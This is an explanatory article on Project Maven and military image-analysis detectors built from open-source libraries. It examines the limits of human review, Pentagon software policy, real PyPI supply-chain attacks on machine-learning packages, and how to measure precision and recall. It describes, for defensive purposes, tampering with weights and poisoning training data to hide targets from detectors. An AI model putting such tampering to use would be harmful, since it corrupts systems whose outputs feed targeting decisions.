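# Military use of open-source machine learning for image analysis, and human review as a safeguard

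## How automated image analysis works and why human review was promised

Since 2017 the United States military has used machine learning to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video and, more recently, in satellite photographs. Part of the software comes from open-source libraries, which are published code that anyone may use and change under its licence. The best-known programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017. Officials and suppliers who defend such programmes commonly point to human review, meaning that a person looks at what the software has found before anyone relies on it.

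Google gave an early version of that assurance after the technology site Gizmodo reported in March 2018 that the company was supplying Project Maven and that some employees were angry about it. A Google spokesperson replied that the project was a pilot, that Google was providing open-source interfaces to TensorFlow (its library for building machine learning models) to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". C4ISRNet's *Google is helping the Pentagon learn how to analyze drone footage* (2018) quotes the statement most fully. In *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, Vanian (2018) reports receiving the same assurance directly from Google, which also admitted that military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns".

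Google claimed that the tools are public, that a person checks the results, and that the purpose is limited. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, so they are worth examining separately.

The claim about public tools holds for TensorFlow itself, but not for everything Google's engineers made with it. Google released TensorFlow as open source in 2015, and The Next Web's *Googlers are furious about their AI being used with military drones* (2018) traced it to the image search in Google Photos. But Google did more for Maven than offer a free download. BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* placed the work inside a Pentagon contract with Google's cloud unit. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Google's own algorithms supported Maven in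 Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

The claim about human review concerns a procedure that Google never controlled. The reviewers were the Pentagon's analysts, and the claim does not specify how many images each analyst would check or how long they would have for each one.

"Non-offensive" is the weakest of the three. The spokesperson did not define it, and Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the officer in charge of Maven, had said the previous summer that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". On a charitable reading, the two statements are compatible because finding an object is surveillance and someone else decides whether to fire at it. Google may have meant this. But then the limit applies to what people do after the detection, which neither a software library nor the person checking the picture can control.

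### One image, from camera to decision

Suppose a drone films a road and analysts want to find mobile missile launchers. The software receives the video as a series of still frames. A model called a detector processes each frame and outputs a box, a label, and a confidence score for every object it finds. The confidence score is the detector's own rating of that detection, usually between 0 and 1.

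In an example with invented numbers, one frame contains three vehicles. The model labels a launcher standing in the open "missile launcher" with a score of 0.90. It gives the same label to a long truck carrying steel pipe, with a score of 0.75, and to a second launcher, under netting, with a score of 0.40. Someone has set the threshold at 0.60, so only detections scoring above that go to a person. The first two detections become flags, but the screen doesn't show the third at all.

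A human reviewer then accepts or rejects each flag. In the Maven Smart System, the platform that the company Palantir built to display Maven's detections alongside other data, a possible target appears in a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. If the reviewer sees that the long vehicle is a truck and rejects the flag, the detection goes no further. If the reviewer accepts it, the pipe truck is entered as a "missile launcher", with a person's approval attached, in a report or a target file, which is a record of something that a commander may later decide to strike. Whether to act on the file is a separate decision, often made by someone else.

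The truck is a false alarm, meaning that the detector flagged a target where there is none. The netted launcher is a miss, meaning that the detector did not flag a target that is present. A reviewer can stop the false alarm but not the miss, because only flagged objects reach the reviewer. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would show the reviewer the second launcher, along with every truck that scores between 0.35 and 0.60. Changing the threshold therefore reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other, and it changes the reviewer's workload.

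A library such as TensorFlow supplies general tools for building and training models, whether they detect cats or launchers. A particular detector's responses depend on its training data, the example images in which people have already marked and named the objects. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until its output matches those human labels reasonably well. If the examples contained many launchers and very few trucks with long loads, the detector may well mistake a pipe truck for a launcher, because both look like a long cylinder on wheels.

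In the early Maven work, far more effort went into labelling images than into writing the algorithm. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, an official account of July 2017, reports that Cukor described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python code inside a larger container of software and hardware. Code can be that short when a library supplies most of the functions. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people had labelled more than 150,000 images one by one for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. They needed that many because the same truck looks different from another altitude, at another angle or at a lower resolution. Which vehicles the detector confuses depends on the weights and the labelled images, and publishing the library does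 not make either of them public. An auditor who reads every line of the library will therefore learn very little about those errors.

A person reviews a flag and a person decides whether to act on it, but Google's sentence covered only the review. The two steps are now closer together. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, showed a user turning a point on the map into a detection and moving it into a workflow with a few clicks. The same system then proposes ways to strike it. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him calling this "revolutionary". CSIS adds that a user can compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and then order the strike, without changing systems. Stanley explained that people previously had to move detections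 by hand across eight or nine systems. That was slow, but the handovers presumably gave other people chances to look at the detection again. Where one screen has replaced those handovers, a second look depends on someone writing and enforcing a rule that requires it.

### Too much footage

The Pentagon took up automated image analysis because its cameras recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Allen reported that a single drone of the types Maven started with produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of it. Most of the rest disappeared without anyone having looked at it. The analysts' work was often dull, such as counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide.

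In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. On ordinary assumptions about working days, keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would take roughly 20,000 to 30,000 analysts.

The Department of Defense said its immediate focus was 38 classes of object, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Such a detector can only give labels from its list, so an object outside the list either goes unmarked or gets the label of whatever it most resembles. Cukor said the goal was for one analyst to do two or three times as much work as before. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

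According to Allen, advisers from industry and universities had told the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars fits that description, and the promise of human review looks reasonable for such a task. If the software miscounts or flags the wrong object, an analyst can check the frame and correct the error in a few seconds.

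Stanley explained that Maven began because analysts who stare at screens for 16 hours get tired and distracted and "miss things", so the software was meant to point them to what matters. That is a sensible reason to flag footage, but it makes the safeguard depend on the same people whose fatigue was the original problem, and they now have two or three times as much footage to review. Whether they do better with flags than without should be measured. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System makes validating labels "quick and straightforward", but it reports no measurement of how well people do it.

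Analysts would not watch all the footage even without a detector, so a miss does not always leave the agency worse off. It makes no difference if the detector misses a launcher in footage that nobody would have opened. The agency is worse off when an analyst would have watched the footage but now looks only at what the detector flags. Both situations occur, and an agency that wants to claim an improvement needs to know how much of its imagery falls under each.

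### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven by memo in April 2017 with a team of six, none of them an expert in AI. By early December its first algorithms were supporting real drone missions against the Islamic State, and Allen wrote that month that military users were praising them strongly. According to Kraus's summary of Manson's later history, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after it began to help, more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson had hundreds of interviews and eight years of hindsight, so her account is probably more reliable than Allen's, though she also records a raid in which an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, and Google, under pressure from its staff, decided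 not to renew its contract. Cukor's team had meanwhile begun work with several organisations on a display platform of its own. Palantir's version largely prevailed and became the Maven Smart System, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing for targeting in 2020.

The Maven Smart System became well known through its use in the war in Ukraine. From the spring of 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used it to send Ukrainian forces "points of interest", which often included the location, elevation and time of a possible target. The corps sent 267 of them on its busiest day. In the same year, the Pentagon started to divide Maven up. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services, took over the imagery work, including the production of detectors. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System's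 licences and managed its text functions. NATO bought its own version in 2025. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year plan. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he gave officials 30 days to move oversight from NGA to the CDAO. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the change of status took effect on time. In late November, Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) still referred to a directive to make the change.

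The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office now runs the Maven Smart System. The office was called the CDAO until 13 November 2026, when it was renamed after President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reprinted the announcement, which promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption. Stanley, a former chief of Project Maven, leads the office. His post has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, since August 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

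It is less clear who directs the Maven Smart System inside that office. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm a name to Vincent, but an anonymous source told her that the colonel who had held the post no longer does. The office has removed all but the top two positions from its website. Feinberg had written in March that the new status would "create clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management".

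Different bodies may be responsible for the platform and the detectors, which matters to anyone auditing the programme. Feinberg's order changed who runs the Maven Smart System, but NGA has a separate programme called Maven, which according to Palantir became a programme of record in 2023. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Manson said that, as she read the order, nothing would in theory change for NGA's programme, but that she meant to check. NGA may therefore be the body to ask how often the detectors are wrong, even though the Super Intelligence Office is responsible for the platform.

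The other is ownership. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the platform as owned by the government and developed by Palantir. In his March demonstration, Stanley called it Palantir's software-as-a-service product, and the Marine Corps has access through a licence. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though the contract would settle who owns the platform. Ownership affects who may inspect the system.

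### Error and misuse

In the earlier example of the truck carrying pipe, the detector labels it a missile launcher, a tired reviewer accepts the flag, and the truck enters a target file. Human review exists to stop this kind of misidentification. The review fails here, but it is checking for the right kind of error, and the image may contain everything the reviewer needs to reject the label.

People can misuse even a correct identification by putting it to a purpose the rules exclude. Suppose the detector labels a vehicle a truck and the reviewer correctly accepts the label. The programme's rules allow only traffic counting, but a month later somebody searches the stored detections, works out where one driver goes every evening, and puts the driver on a target list. The reviewer made no mistake, because reviewing the flag only meant checking whether the vehicle was a truck.

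Allen anticipated this in 2017, while praising the project. He wrote that the stakes are fairly low when AI merely counts cars, but that the same drone data can help establish whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities and may therefore be lawfully attacked. Moving from the first use to the second requires no new camera or detector. Better accuracy doesn't prevent misuse and may make it worse, because a reliable record of who drove where is more useful to someone who wants it for a forbidden purpose.

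Error and misuse can overlap. An agency that takes a detector approved for desert roads and runs it over a city may be breaking a rule, and it will probably get more wrong flags as well. But the two call for different remedies, and misuse exists only relative to a rule, whereas mistaking a truck for a launcher is an error under any rule. Whether a use was "offensive" depends on how the word was defined beforehand, and Google's spokesperson left it undefined. The points of interest that went to Ukraine were lawful under American policy, as far as anyone has shown, and no rule then in force seems to have excluded them. On most readings of Google's 2018 statement they would not have counted as non-offensive, but Google had left by then and the statement did not bind anyone.

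Anyone judging such a programme who is told that a human reviews every flag still needs to find out whether the review catches wrong flags and whether it limits what people do with correct ones.

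## Choosing open-source libraries and checking them before use

Long before a reviewer sees a detector's first flag, engineers decide which published code to use, where to download it and how closely to check it. A poor choice sometimes produces wrong flags, which a reviewer can reject. Other faults do not appear on the reviewer's screen, so someone has to find them before the software goes into use.

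### What an agency can download

Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch are the most general kind of published software. They do the calculations for training models and contain nothing specific to trucks or launchers.

Detection toolkits build on a framework and supply one or more detector designs, with the code to train and run them. Models in the YOLO ("you only look once") family predict every box in an image in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for video. Detectron2, from Facebook's research laboratory, and MMDetection, which began at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, each include many designs so that engineers can compare them on the same images.

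Engineers can also download the weights of a vision model already trained on a large number of ordinary photographs. Much of what the model has learned about edges, textures and shapes is useful for aerial images too, so an agency that starts from these weights needs fewer labelled images of its own. But it also inherits any faults in the original training data, which the publisher may not have fully described.

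Governments publish data and code too. In 2018 NGA and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, released xView, a set of satellite images in which people had marked about a million objects in 60 classes. The two organizations offered prizes for the best detectors. Later xView competitions covered building damage after disasters and vessels that fish without broadcasting their position.

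The Pentagon has also paid for software that tests detectors. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide presentation, lists eleven tools in a programme called JATIC, which started with image classification and object detection. Five of the eleven were already open source, including libraries from IBM and MIT. Kitware (2024), one of the contractors, later described NRTK, its toolkit for simulating realistic image faults, as open source too. NRTK's public manual, *JATIC Interoperability*, explains how to connect the toolkit to another JATIC library. An outside engineer can therefore examine at least some of the tools the Pentagon uses to test its detectors, even where the detectors are secret.

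### What the agency has to add

None of these downloads will identify missile launchers without retraining. xView has several classes of truck but none for launchers, so a detector trained on it alone would probably label a launcher as a truck, if it marked the launcher at all. The agency has to supply images of launchers, pay people to label them, and retrain the model on the labeled images.

Labelling is expensive, and labels have to be kept up to date. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, explains in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst can often make do with knowing that an object is a tank, while a targeting team may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Such detailed labels are hard to obtain, and they go out of date as the other side modifies its equipment or camouflages it differently. A news item on NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT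 means geospatial intelligence) describes a planned purchase of labelling services worth more than $700 million, probably spread over several years. According to the same item, worldwide spending on data labelling was about $800 million two years earlier.

The agency also needs an interface, such as the Maven Smart System, that shows people what the software has flagged. And it needs staff to maintain all this, because the published components keep changing after the agency copies them.

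### The Pentagon's rules on open source

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, sets out current Pentagon policy on choosing software. It requires every part of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) to consider existing software, open-source software and commercial products before developing anything new. Each part should also try freely licensed open-source software before buying a supported or proprietary version.

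An earlier memo, the Department of Defense's *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), summarized the same preference as "Adopt, Buy, Create". The Department of War still listed that memo among its policies in July 2026, and the memo explains the reasoning more fully than the new instruction does. It also makes program managers ultimately responsible for the suitability of the components in their systems, so an auditor can identify who is responsible. If a manager leaves the selection to a contractor, the contract should make the contractor accountable for that choice.

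The 2026 instruction requires a programme to address six risks for any outside component. The programme must ask whether someone will keep supporting the component, whether its source is trustworthy, what other packages it needs, how its developers handle security, whether users can verify that a release is genuine, and whether an adversary could influence the project. For any substantial open-source component, the programme must also examine who has authority to change the code, how carefully the project reviews contributions, and what the licence requires. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of every component in the system, including the packages that other packages bring in.

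The instruction exempts software that a programme develops with research or prototype money, until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Many detectors begin under this exemption. Maven had algorithms in live use within about eight months, and a team working at that speed may choose its components before anyone applies the rules to them. Someone then has to reconstruct the history of those components when the exemption ends. An auditor should ask when the exemption ended for a given detector and what the programme checked then.

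It is also unclear how far the instruction covers weights. It defines the bill of materials as an inventory of software components and dependencies. A separate paragraph requires a record of models and datasets, but only those "used to generate or test software", which seems to refer to coding assistants. Neither provision clearly covers a detector's own weights and training images. The instruction does require every "AI-enabled capability" to meet measurable benchmarks before deployment and to be monitored afterwards, so a detector must still be tested. But anyone who wants to know where its weights came from should ask for that record separately, since the bill of materials may not include it.

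NGA's detectors may also have to meet a second set of rules. The agency belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and the instruction does not change the Director of National Intelligence's policies on protecting intelligence systems. NGA has also announced a pilot scheme for accrediting computer vision models, which would examine the model itself as well as the code around it.

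### One adoption from selection to update

Suppose an agency wants to use an open-source toolkit, built on PyTorch, to find missile launchers in satellite images.

The engineers first try several toolkits on a sample of the agency's own images, which they can do the same afternoon because open-source software requires no purchase. Then they look into who maintains each candidate. A toolkit that one person updates in the evenings is a risk however well it performs. If MMDetection is on the list, they should also assess the risk of foreign influence, because it originated in Hong Kong. According to the 2022 memo, a law on suppliers with obligations to foreign governments exempts open-source software, so the program manager has to judge this risk without a legal rule. The toolkit's origin need not disqualify it, but the manager should be able to show that someone considered the issue.

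Once the engineers have chosen a toolkit, they take one fixed version and scan it. Scanning software lists all the packages the toolkit needs and compares them with public records of known vulnerabilities. The 2026 instruction also calls for further tests, including feeding the program malformed input and trying to break into it. These checks help show whether the software is safe to run, but a toolkit that passes them all can still produce a detector that mistakes pipe trucks for launchers.

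Next, an authorising official, who accepts the security risk on the department's behalf, decides whether the toolkit may run on the restricted network that holds the imagery. This can be slow. The Department of Defense's *Accelerating Secure Software*, a memo to the department's senior leaders, says that "lengthy, outdated cybersecurity authorization processes" hinder continuous delivery. The 2026 instruction is meant to save time by having officials accept evidence that another part of the department has already produced. Reusing evidence is reasonable when checking the security of an identical version, but not when checking accuracy, because a toolkit that finds ships well in one agency's harbour images may not find launchers well.

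The agency then retrains the model inside the restricted network, where the labelled military images are. Pierson reports that classification rules routinely keep developers away from the data they need to retrain a model as an adversary adapts. The people who know the software best may therefore be unable to help, because they cannot see the images on which the detector fails. Analysts who can see those images may not know how to fix the detector.

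Retraining the toolkit with new labels can also change what it detects, without any new download. The same approved code could learn to pick out a certain kind of house or car. Approval to run software on a network therefore guards against misuse only if it also specifies the objects and purposes covered.

The last step is updating, which recurs for as long as the system is in service. Pierson complains that approval processes "freeze models in time" while conditions change. But updating too freely is also risky. A new release of a library may, for example, resize images slightly differently before they reach the detector, which can shift confidence scores even if the weights are unchanged. If a launcher's score falls from 0.62 to 0.58 and the threshold is 0.60, the launcher disappears from the reviewer's screen. The agency therefore has to retest the detector after a library update as well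 as after retraining. CDAO's slides recommend building the tests into the system that manages the models, so that they run automatically each time.

### Open software or a closed product

Anyone can read open-source code, and the 2022 memo argues that wide public review finds defects that a small team would overlook. This is a real advantage for security but a smaller one for accuracy, since the weights and labels remain private. With a closed product, a contract can give the agency the right to inspect the code and test the weights. For someone worried about wrong flags, the right to test the weights is more valuable, and using open-source libraries does not give the agency that right if a contractor owns the trained model.

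The memo notes that open-source software usually has no per-user fee and that users can share the work of maintaining it. A programme that makes its own version loses the benefit of shared maintenance, because it has to fix that version separately as it diverges from the public one. The memo therefore tells programmes to avoid creating Pentagon-specific copies wherever possible. In image analysis, the licence is likely to cost little compared with labelling the images.

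Open-source software is quicker to experiment with than closed software. The advantage shrinks when the software has to enter a restricted network, because open and closed components both need evidence and approval.

Open-source code may also make an agency less dependent on one supplier. The memo says it should, because several companies can maintain the same code, but adds that a system's design can still tie the agency to one of them. *The NGA Maven Program*, a brochure from Everforth ECS, which integrates Maven's components for NGA, also promises an open architecture that avoids "vendor-lock". A contractor's brochure is weak evidence that a customer could leave. A better test is whether the agency owns the labelled images and trained weights, because it could then give them to another company. Otherwise, it would have to pay for the labelling again to change supplier, even if all the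 libraries were free.

Most fielded systems mix open and closed parts. Maven has at various times combined TensorFlow, Google's own algorithms, detectors that NGA manages and Palantir's commercial platform. Closed products usually contain open-source libraries, which is why the 2026 instruction requires the bill of materials to list the parts inside commercial software too.

Armed forces in other countries can download the same libraries, but that does not show which of them use them. A report that a Ukrainian or Russian drone "uses AI" does not establish whether its makers adapted a public YOLO model, bought a product or wrote their own code, and the same is true of claims about China, Britain or France. Reliable evidence would be a document from the maker or user that names the software, or a competent examination of captured equipment. There is little such evidence even for the United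 States. Google named TensorFlow in 2018, but NGA's detectors may use different software now, and the Everforth ECS brochure names no open-source library.

### Tampering with published packages

Programmers get most of this software from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site from which they can install a package and its dependencies with one command. Since 2022, attackers have repeatedly slipped malicious code into machine learning packages there.

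One of those packages was a detection toolkit from Ultralytics, which publishes widely used YOLO detectors. The package had almost 60 million downloads by late 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). On 4 December 2024 a malicious version, 8.3.41, appeared on PyPI. The added code downloaded a program that uses the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The next day the maintainers released 8.3.42 as the safe replacement. ReversingLabs, a software security company, found that it contained the same malicious code, because the maintainers had not located the source of the problem. An agency that promptly installed this official fix would therefore have installed the malicious code. The maintainers published a clean version later that day, but two more malicious versions followed on 7 December.

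Reading the public source code would not have revealed the malicious code. OSV's *A number of releases of ultralytics contained malicious crypto miner software* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the code was in the packages on PyPI but not in the project's public source repository. The attackers had added it while the project's automated system was turning the source into a package. This seriously qualifies the argument that open-source software is safe because anyone can read it, since the code people install can differ from the public source.

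PyTorch had a similar problem two years earlier, though only in its nightly builds, the experimental versions produced daily. Those builds needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own site. Somebody put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and the installer gave PyPI's version priority. The malicious package could collect files and passwords from a user's machine and send them out. PyTorch warned everyone who had installed a Linux nightly build with that installer between 25 and 30 December 2022 to remove it. Users of the stable releases were not affected, which is a good reason to keep experimental builds off operational systems.

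Attacks have continued in 2026, including one on LiteLLM, a library for working with language models. LiteLLM is not an imagery library, but the attack came through the same channel. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces it to Trivy, a security scanner. Attackers exploited Trivy and obtained a credential that let them publish false versions of LiteLLM. Users downloaded those versions more than 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version available. An agency should therefore check its scanner as carefully as the software it scans, since a scanner often has access to everything else.

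PyTorch Lightning, a framework that simplifies training on top of PyTorch (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*), was also compromised at the end of April 2026. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces a notice in which the developers say that the affected versions contained code that seemed designed to steal credentials. The security company Safety noticed that the malicious releases came from a different computing environment than the genuine ones. The project normally publishes three related packages within seconds of one another, but this time only one appeared. Safety concludes in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* that someone probably used valid publishing credentials outside the normal process. How they got the credentials was still unknown.

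The attackers in these cases wanted credentials or computing power, and no military system appears in PyPI's or PyTorch's accounts of the attacks. None of the attackers seem to have tried to change a detector's output. But code that can read a user's files can often change them too, including the files that store a detector's weights.

### Which defences would have worked

The simplest defence is to fix the version of each package. Engineers record the version they have approved and its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The installer then rejects anything else. An agency that had fixed an earlier version of Ultralytics or LiteLLM would have been safe from the false releases. The checksum is necessary because a version number alone does not show that the file is the one the engineers approved.

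A team that fixes a version must still decide when to move to a newer one. PyPI suggests waiting, for instance three days, before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have kept out the false LiteLLM versions, which were available for only hours, but not torchtriton, which was available for about five days over Christmas. Waiting works only because other people install the release first and report problems. It also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI recommends making an exception for them. A military approval process that takes weeks incidentally gives much the same protection.

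Provenance records are a third defence. They are digitally signed and show which source code and automated process produced a package. In the Ultralytics attack, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attackers published the first two malicious releases through the project's own publishing process, which they had corrupted, so the provenance looked normal. They published the later two with an old credential that the project had never cancelled, and those releases had no provenance. Requiring provenance at installation would probably have blocked only the later two. The records for the first two still helped investigators, who could see at once that the fault lay in the source or the build process.

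The bill of materials is most useful after an attack becomes public. With a complete list, an agency can find out in minutes whether it holds an affected version. The list has to include the dependencies of dependencies. Without them, a team that had installed a nightly build of PyTorch would not have found torchtriton on its list, and might never have heard of it.

The restricted network gives some protection, because malicious code cannot send stolen passwords out of it. But engineers usually download packages first on an ordinary internet-connected computer, which is exposed. When PyPI removes a malicious release, any copy that an agency has already moved onto its restricted network stays there until someone compares the agency's list of packages with public warnings.

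### Altered weights and bad training data

Weights need separate checks because some older file formats for models can store instructions along with the numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it opens the file. Safer formats store only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged. PyTorch lists one such format, Safetensors, among its projects. An agency can require a safe format for every model it brings in and open files in any other format only on an isolated machine.

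A safe file format does not guarantee that the weights inside are correct. PyPI advises software projects to refuse opaque files from contributors, because neither people nor tools can easily review them. Weights are opaque too, since an engineer cannot tell from reading them how the detector will respond to an image of a launcher. The practical defence is to sign the file once the model has passed its tests, and to check before each use that the file has not changed. The signature shows only that nobody has changed the weights since signing, so it does not reveal faults that were already there.

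A model's weights can be faulty from the start because of its training data. Someone may poison the data by deliberately adding to it or altering it so that the model learns a wrong answer, perhaps only in narrow circumstances. Careless labelling can do the same damage and is surely more common. To guard against both, the agency records where each image came from and who labelled it, has a second group label a sample again, and keeps test images from a separate source. One of the JATIC tools uses a model's own output to find labels that are probably wrong. Pierson writes that NGA already requires the imagery behind its analysis to be consistent and of known provenance. A pretrained model from the public internet has had none of these checks, so the agency has to either rely on testing it or train a model on data whose history it knows.

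A fault in one set of model weights can spread to many systems. NGA feeds Maven's data and detections into several other platforms, and it intends to supply models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems. Each recipient can easily check a model's signature, but few could repeat the tests, so they rely heavily on NGA having done them properly.

### What a reviewer would notice

Human review offers almost no protection against any of this. Past attacks have secretly mined cryptocurrency, which may slow a detector down, or leaked passwords, which may not affect how it runs. In both cases, the boxes and scores on the reviewer's screen would stay the same, so the reviewer could judge every flag correctly for a year without learning that anything was wrong.

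Even if altered weights changed the flags, reviewers would have little evidence of the tampering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a month's imagery contains 100 launchers. The detector flags 90 of them and also raises 20 false alarms. Someone then alters the weights so that the detector ignores launchers with a certain paint pattern. Ten of the 100 have that pattern, and the detector previously flagged nine of them. Reviewers now receive 81 correct flags and 20 wrong ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from about 82 per cent to about 80 per cent, which is too small a drop for reviewers to notice. They also don't know how many launchers the imagery contains, so the nine missing flags look like a month with slightly fewer launchers.

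If the alteration instead made the detector label a harmless vehicle as a launcher, a careful reviewer could reject the flag, which might prevent a strike on the wrong vehicle. But to the reviewer it would look like an ordinary detector error, as with the pipe truck. The image would not show whether the cause was tampering, poor labels or a recent library update, and a supervisor who saw rejections rise over several weeks could reasonably suspect any of them. The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to compare the checksum of the weights in use with the checksum of the weights that passed the tests. An engineer can do this in a few minutes if somebody recorded the original checksum.

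## Measuring how often the detector is wrong

A matching checksum shows that the weights in use are the ones that passed the tests, but how useful that is depends on what the tests measured. A detector described as "90 per cent accurate" may be right in nine out of ten of its flags, or it may find nine out of ten launchers while more than nine out of ten of its flags are wrong.

### Precision, recall and base rate

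Engineers measure a detector's errors with two ratios. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects present that it flags.

precision = right flags ÷ all flags

recall = objects flagged ÷ all objects present

False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the object is in the imagery the agency searches. Software usually cuts satellite images into small squares, or tiles, so the base rate is:

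base rate = tiles containing the object ÷ all tiles searched

As an invented example, suppose an agency searches 10,000 tiles of desert, and 20 of them contain one missile launcher each. The detector's recall is 90 per cent, so it flags 18 of the launchers, and reviewers never see the other two. It also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the 9,980 empty tiles, or about 200 tiles. Reviewers therefore receive about 218 flags, of which 18 are right, so precision is about 8 per cent.

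Most of the detector's flags are false alarms, even though it wrongly flags only 2 per cent of empty tiles. There are about 500 empty tiles for every launcher, and 2 per cent of 500 is ten, so the detector raises about ten false alarms per launcher.

An "accuracy" figure can hide the problem. If accuracy means the share of tiles the detector classified correctly, this detector scores 98 per cent, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.8 per cent, because 9,980 of the tiles are empty.

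Now suppose the agency runs the same detector over 10,000 tiles of army depots, where 2,000 tiles contain a launcher. It flags 1,800 launchers and raises 160 false alarms on the 8,000 empty tiles. Precision is now about 92 per cent, although nobody has changed the detector. The general formula, where the false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that the detector flags, is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

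| Tiles with a launcher, out of 10,000 | Right flags | False alarms | Precision | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 160 | 92% | 200 |

A supplier who tests on depot images can truthfully report 92 per cent precision to a customer who will get 8 per cent in the desert. If the supplier also gives the recall and the false-alarm rate, the customer can calculate the precision to expect in the desert by putting the desert's base rate into the formula. Nobody knows exactly how many launchers an adversary has there, so the customer should try a range of base rates.

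Even the corrected figure is approximate, because the false-alarm rate also varies by location. It is higher at a depot full of long trucks that resemble launchers than in empty desert, where most tiles contain nothing similar.

An agency can raise the base rate by searching only where other intelligence suggests that launchers are likely to be. Reviewers then see fewer false alarms for each launcher. However, the detector misses any launchers outside the chosen area, and its recall figure does not include these misses because recall covers only the imagery searched.

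### Moving the threshold

The 90 per cent recall and the 2 per cent false-alarm rate apply at only one threshold, and moving the threshold changes both. The next table continues the desert example, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Right flags | False alarms | Precision | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 19 | 499 | 4% | 1 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 30 | 32% | 6 |

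Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 finds one more launcher and adds about 300 false alarms. Raising it to 0.80 removes 170 false alarms but loses four launchers. The best setting depends on how the detections will be used. An agency that wants warning of an attack may tolerate 500 false alarms to find the nineteenth launcher. An agency compiling a target file has good reason to prefer the higher threshold, because a false alarm that a reviewer accepts could lead to a strike on a truck.

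Someone therefore has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. An engineer can supply the table, but whoever is accountable for the consequences should make the choice, and an auditor should be able to find out who made it. The auditor should also check that the programme's reported precision and recall come from the same threshold. Otherwise, a supplier could quote the 32 per cent precision from the bottom row with the 95 per cent recall from the top row, even though no single threshold gives both.

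Only a better detector improves both figures at once. The false-alarm rate would have to fall elevenfold, from 2 per cent to about 0.18 per cent, for the detector to reach 50 per cent precision in the desert without losing any of the 18 launchers.

### Why benchmark scores do not carry over

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are public sets of labelled images such as xView. They usually report mean average precision. For each class of object, they lower the threshold step by step, record precision and recall at each step, and summarise the resulting curve in one number. They then average these numbers over all the classes. A detection typically counts as right if the overlap between its box and the human-drawn box is large enough, often at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

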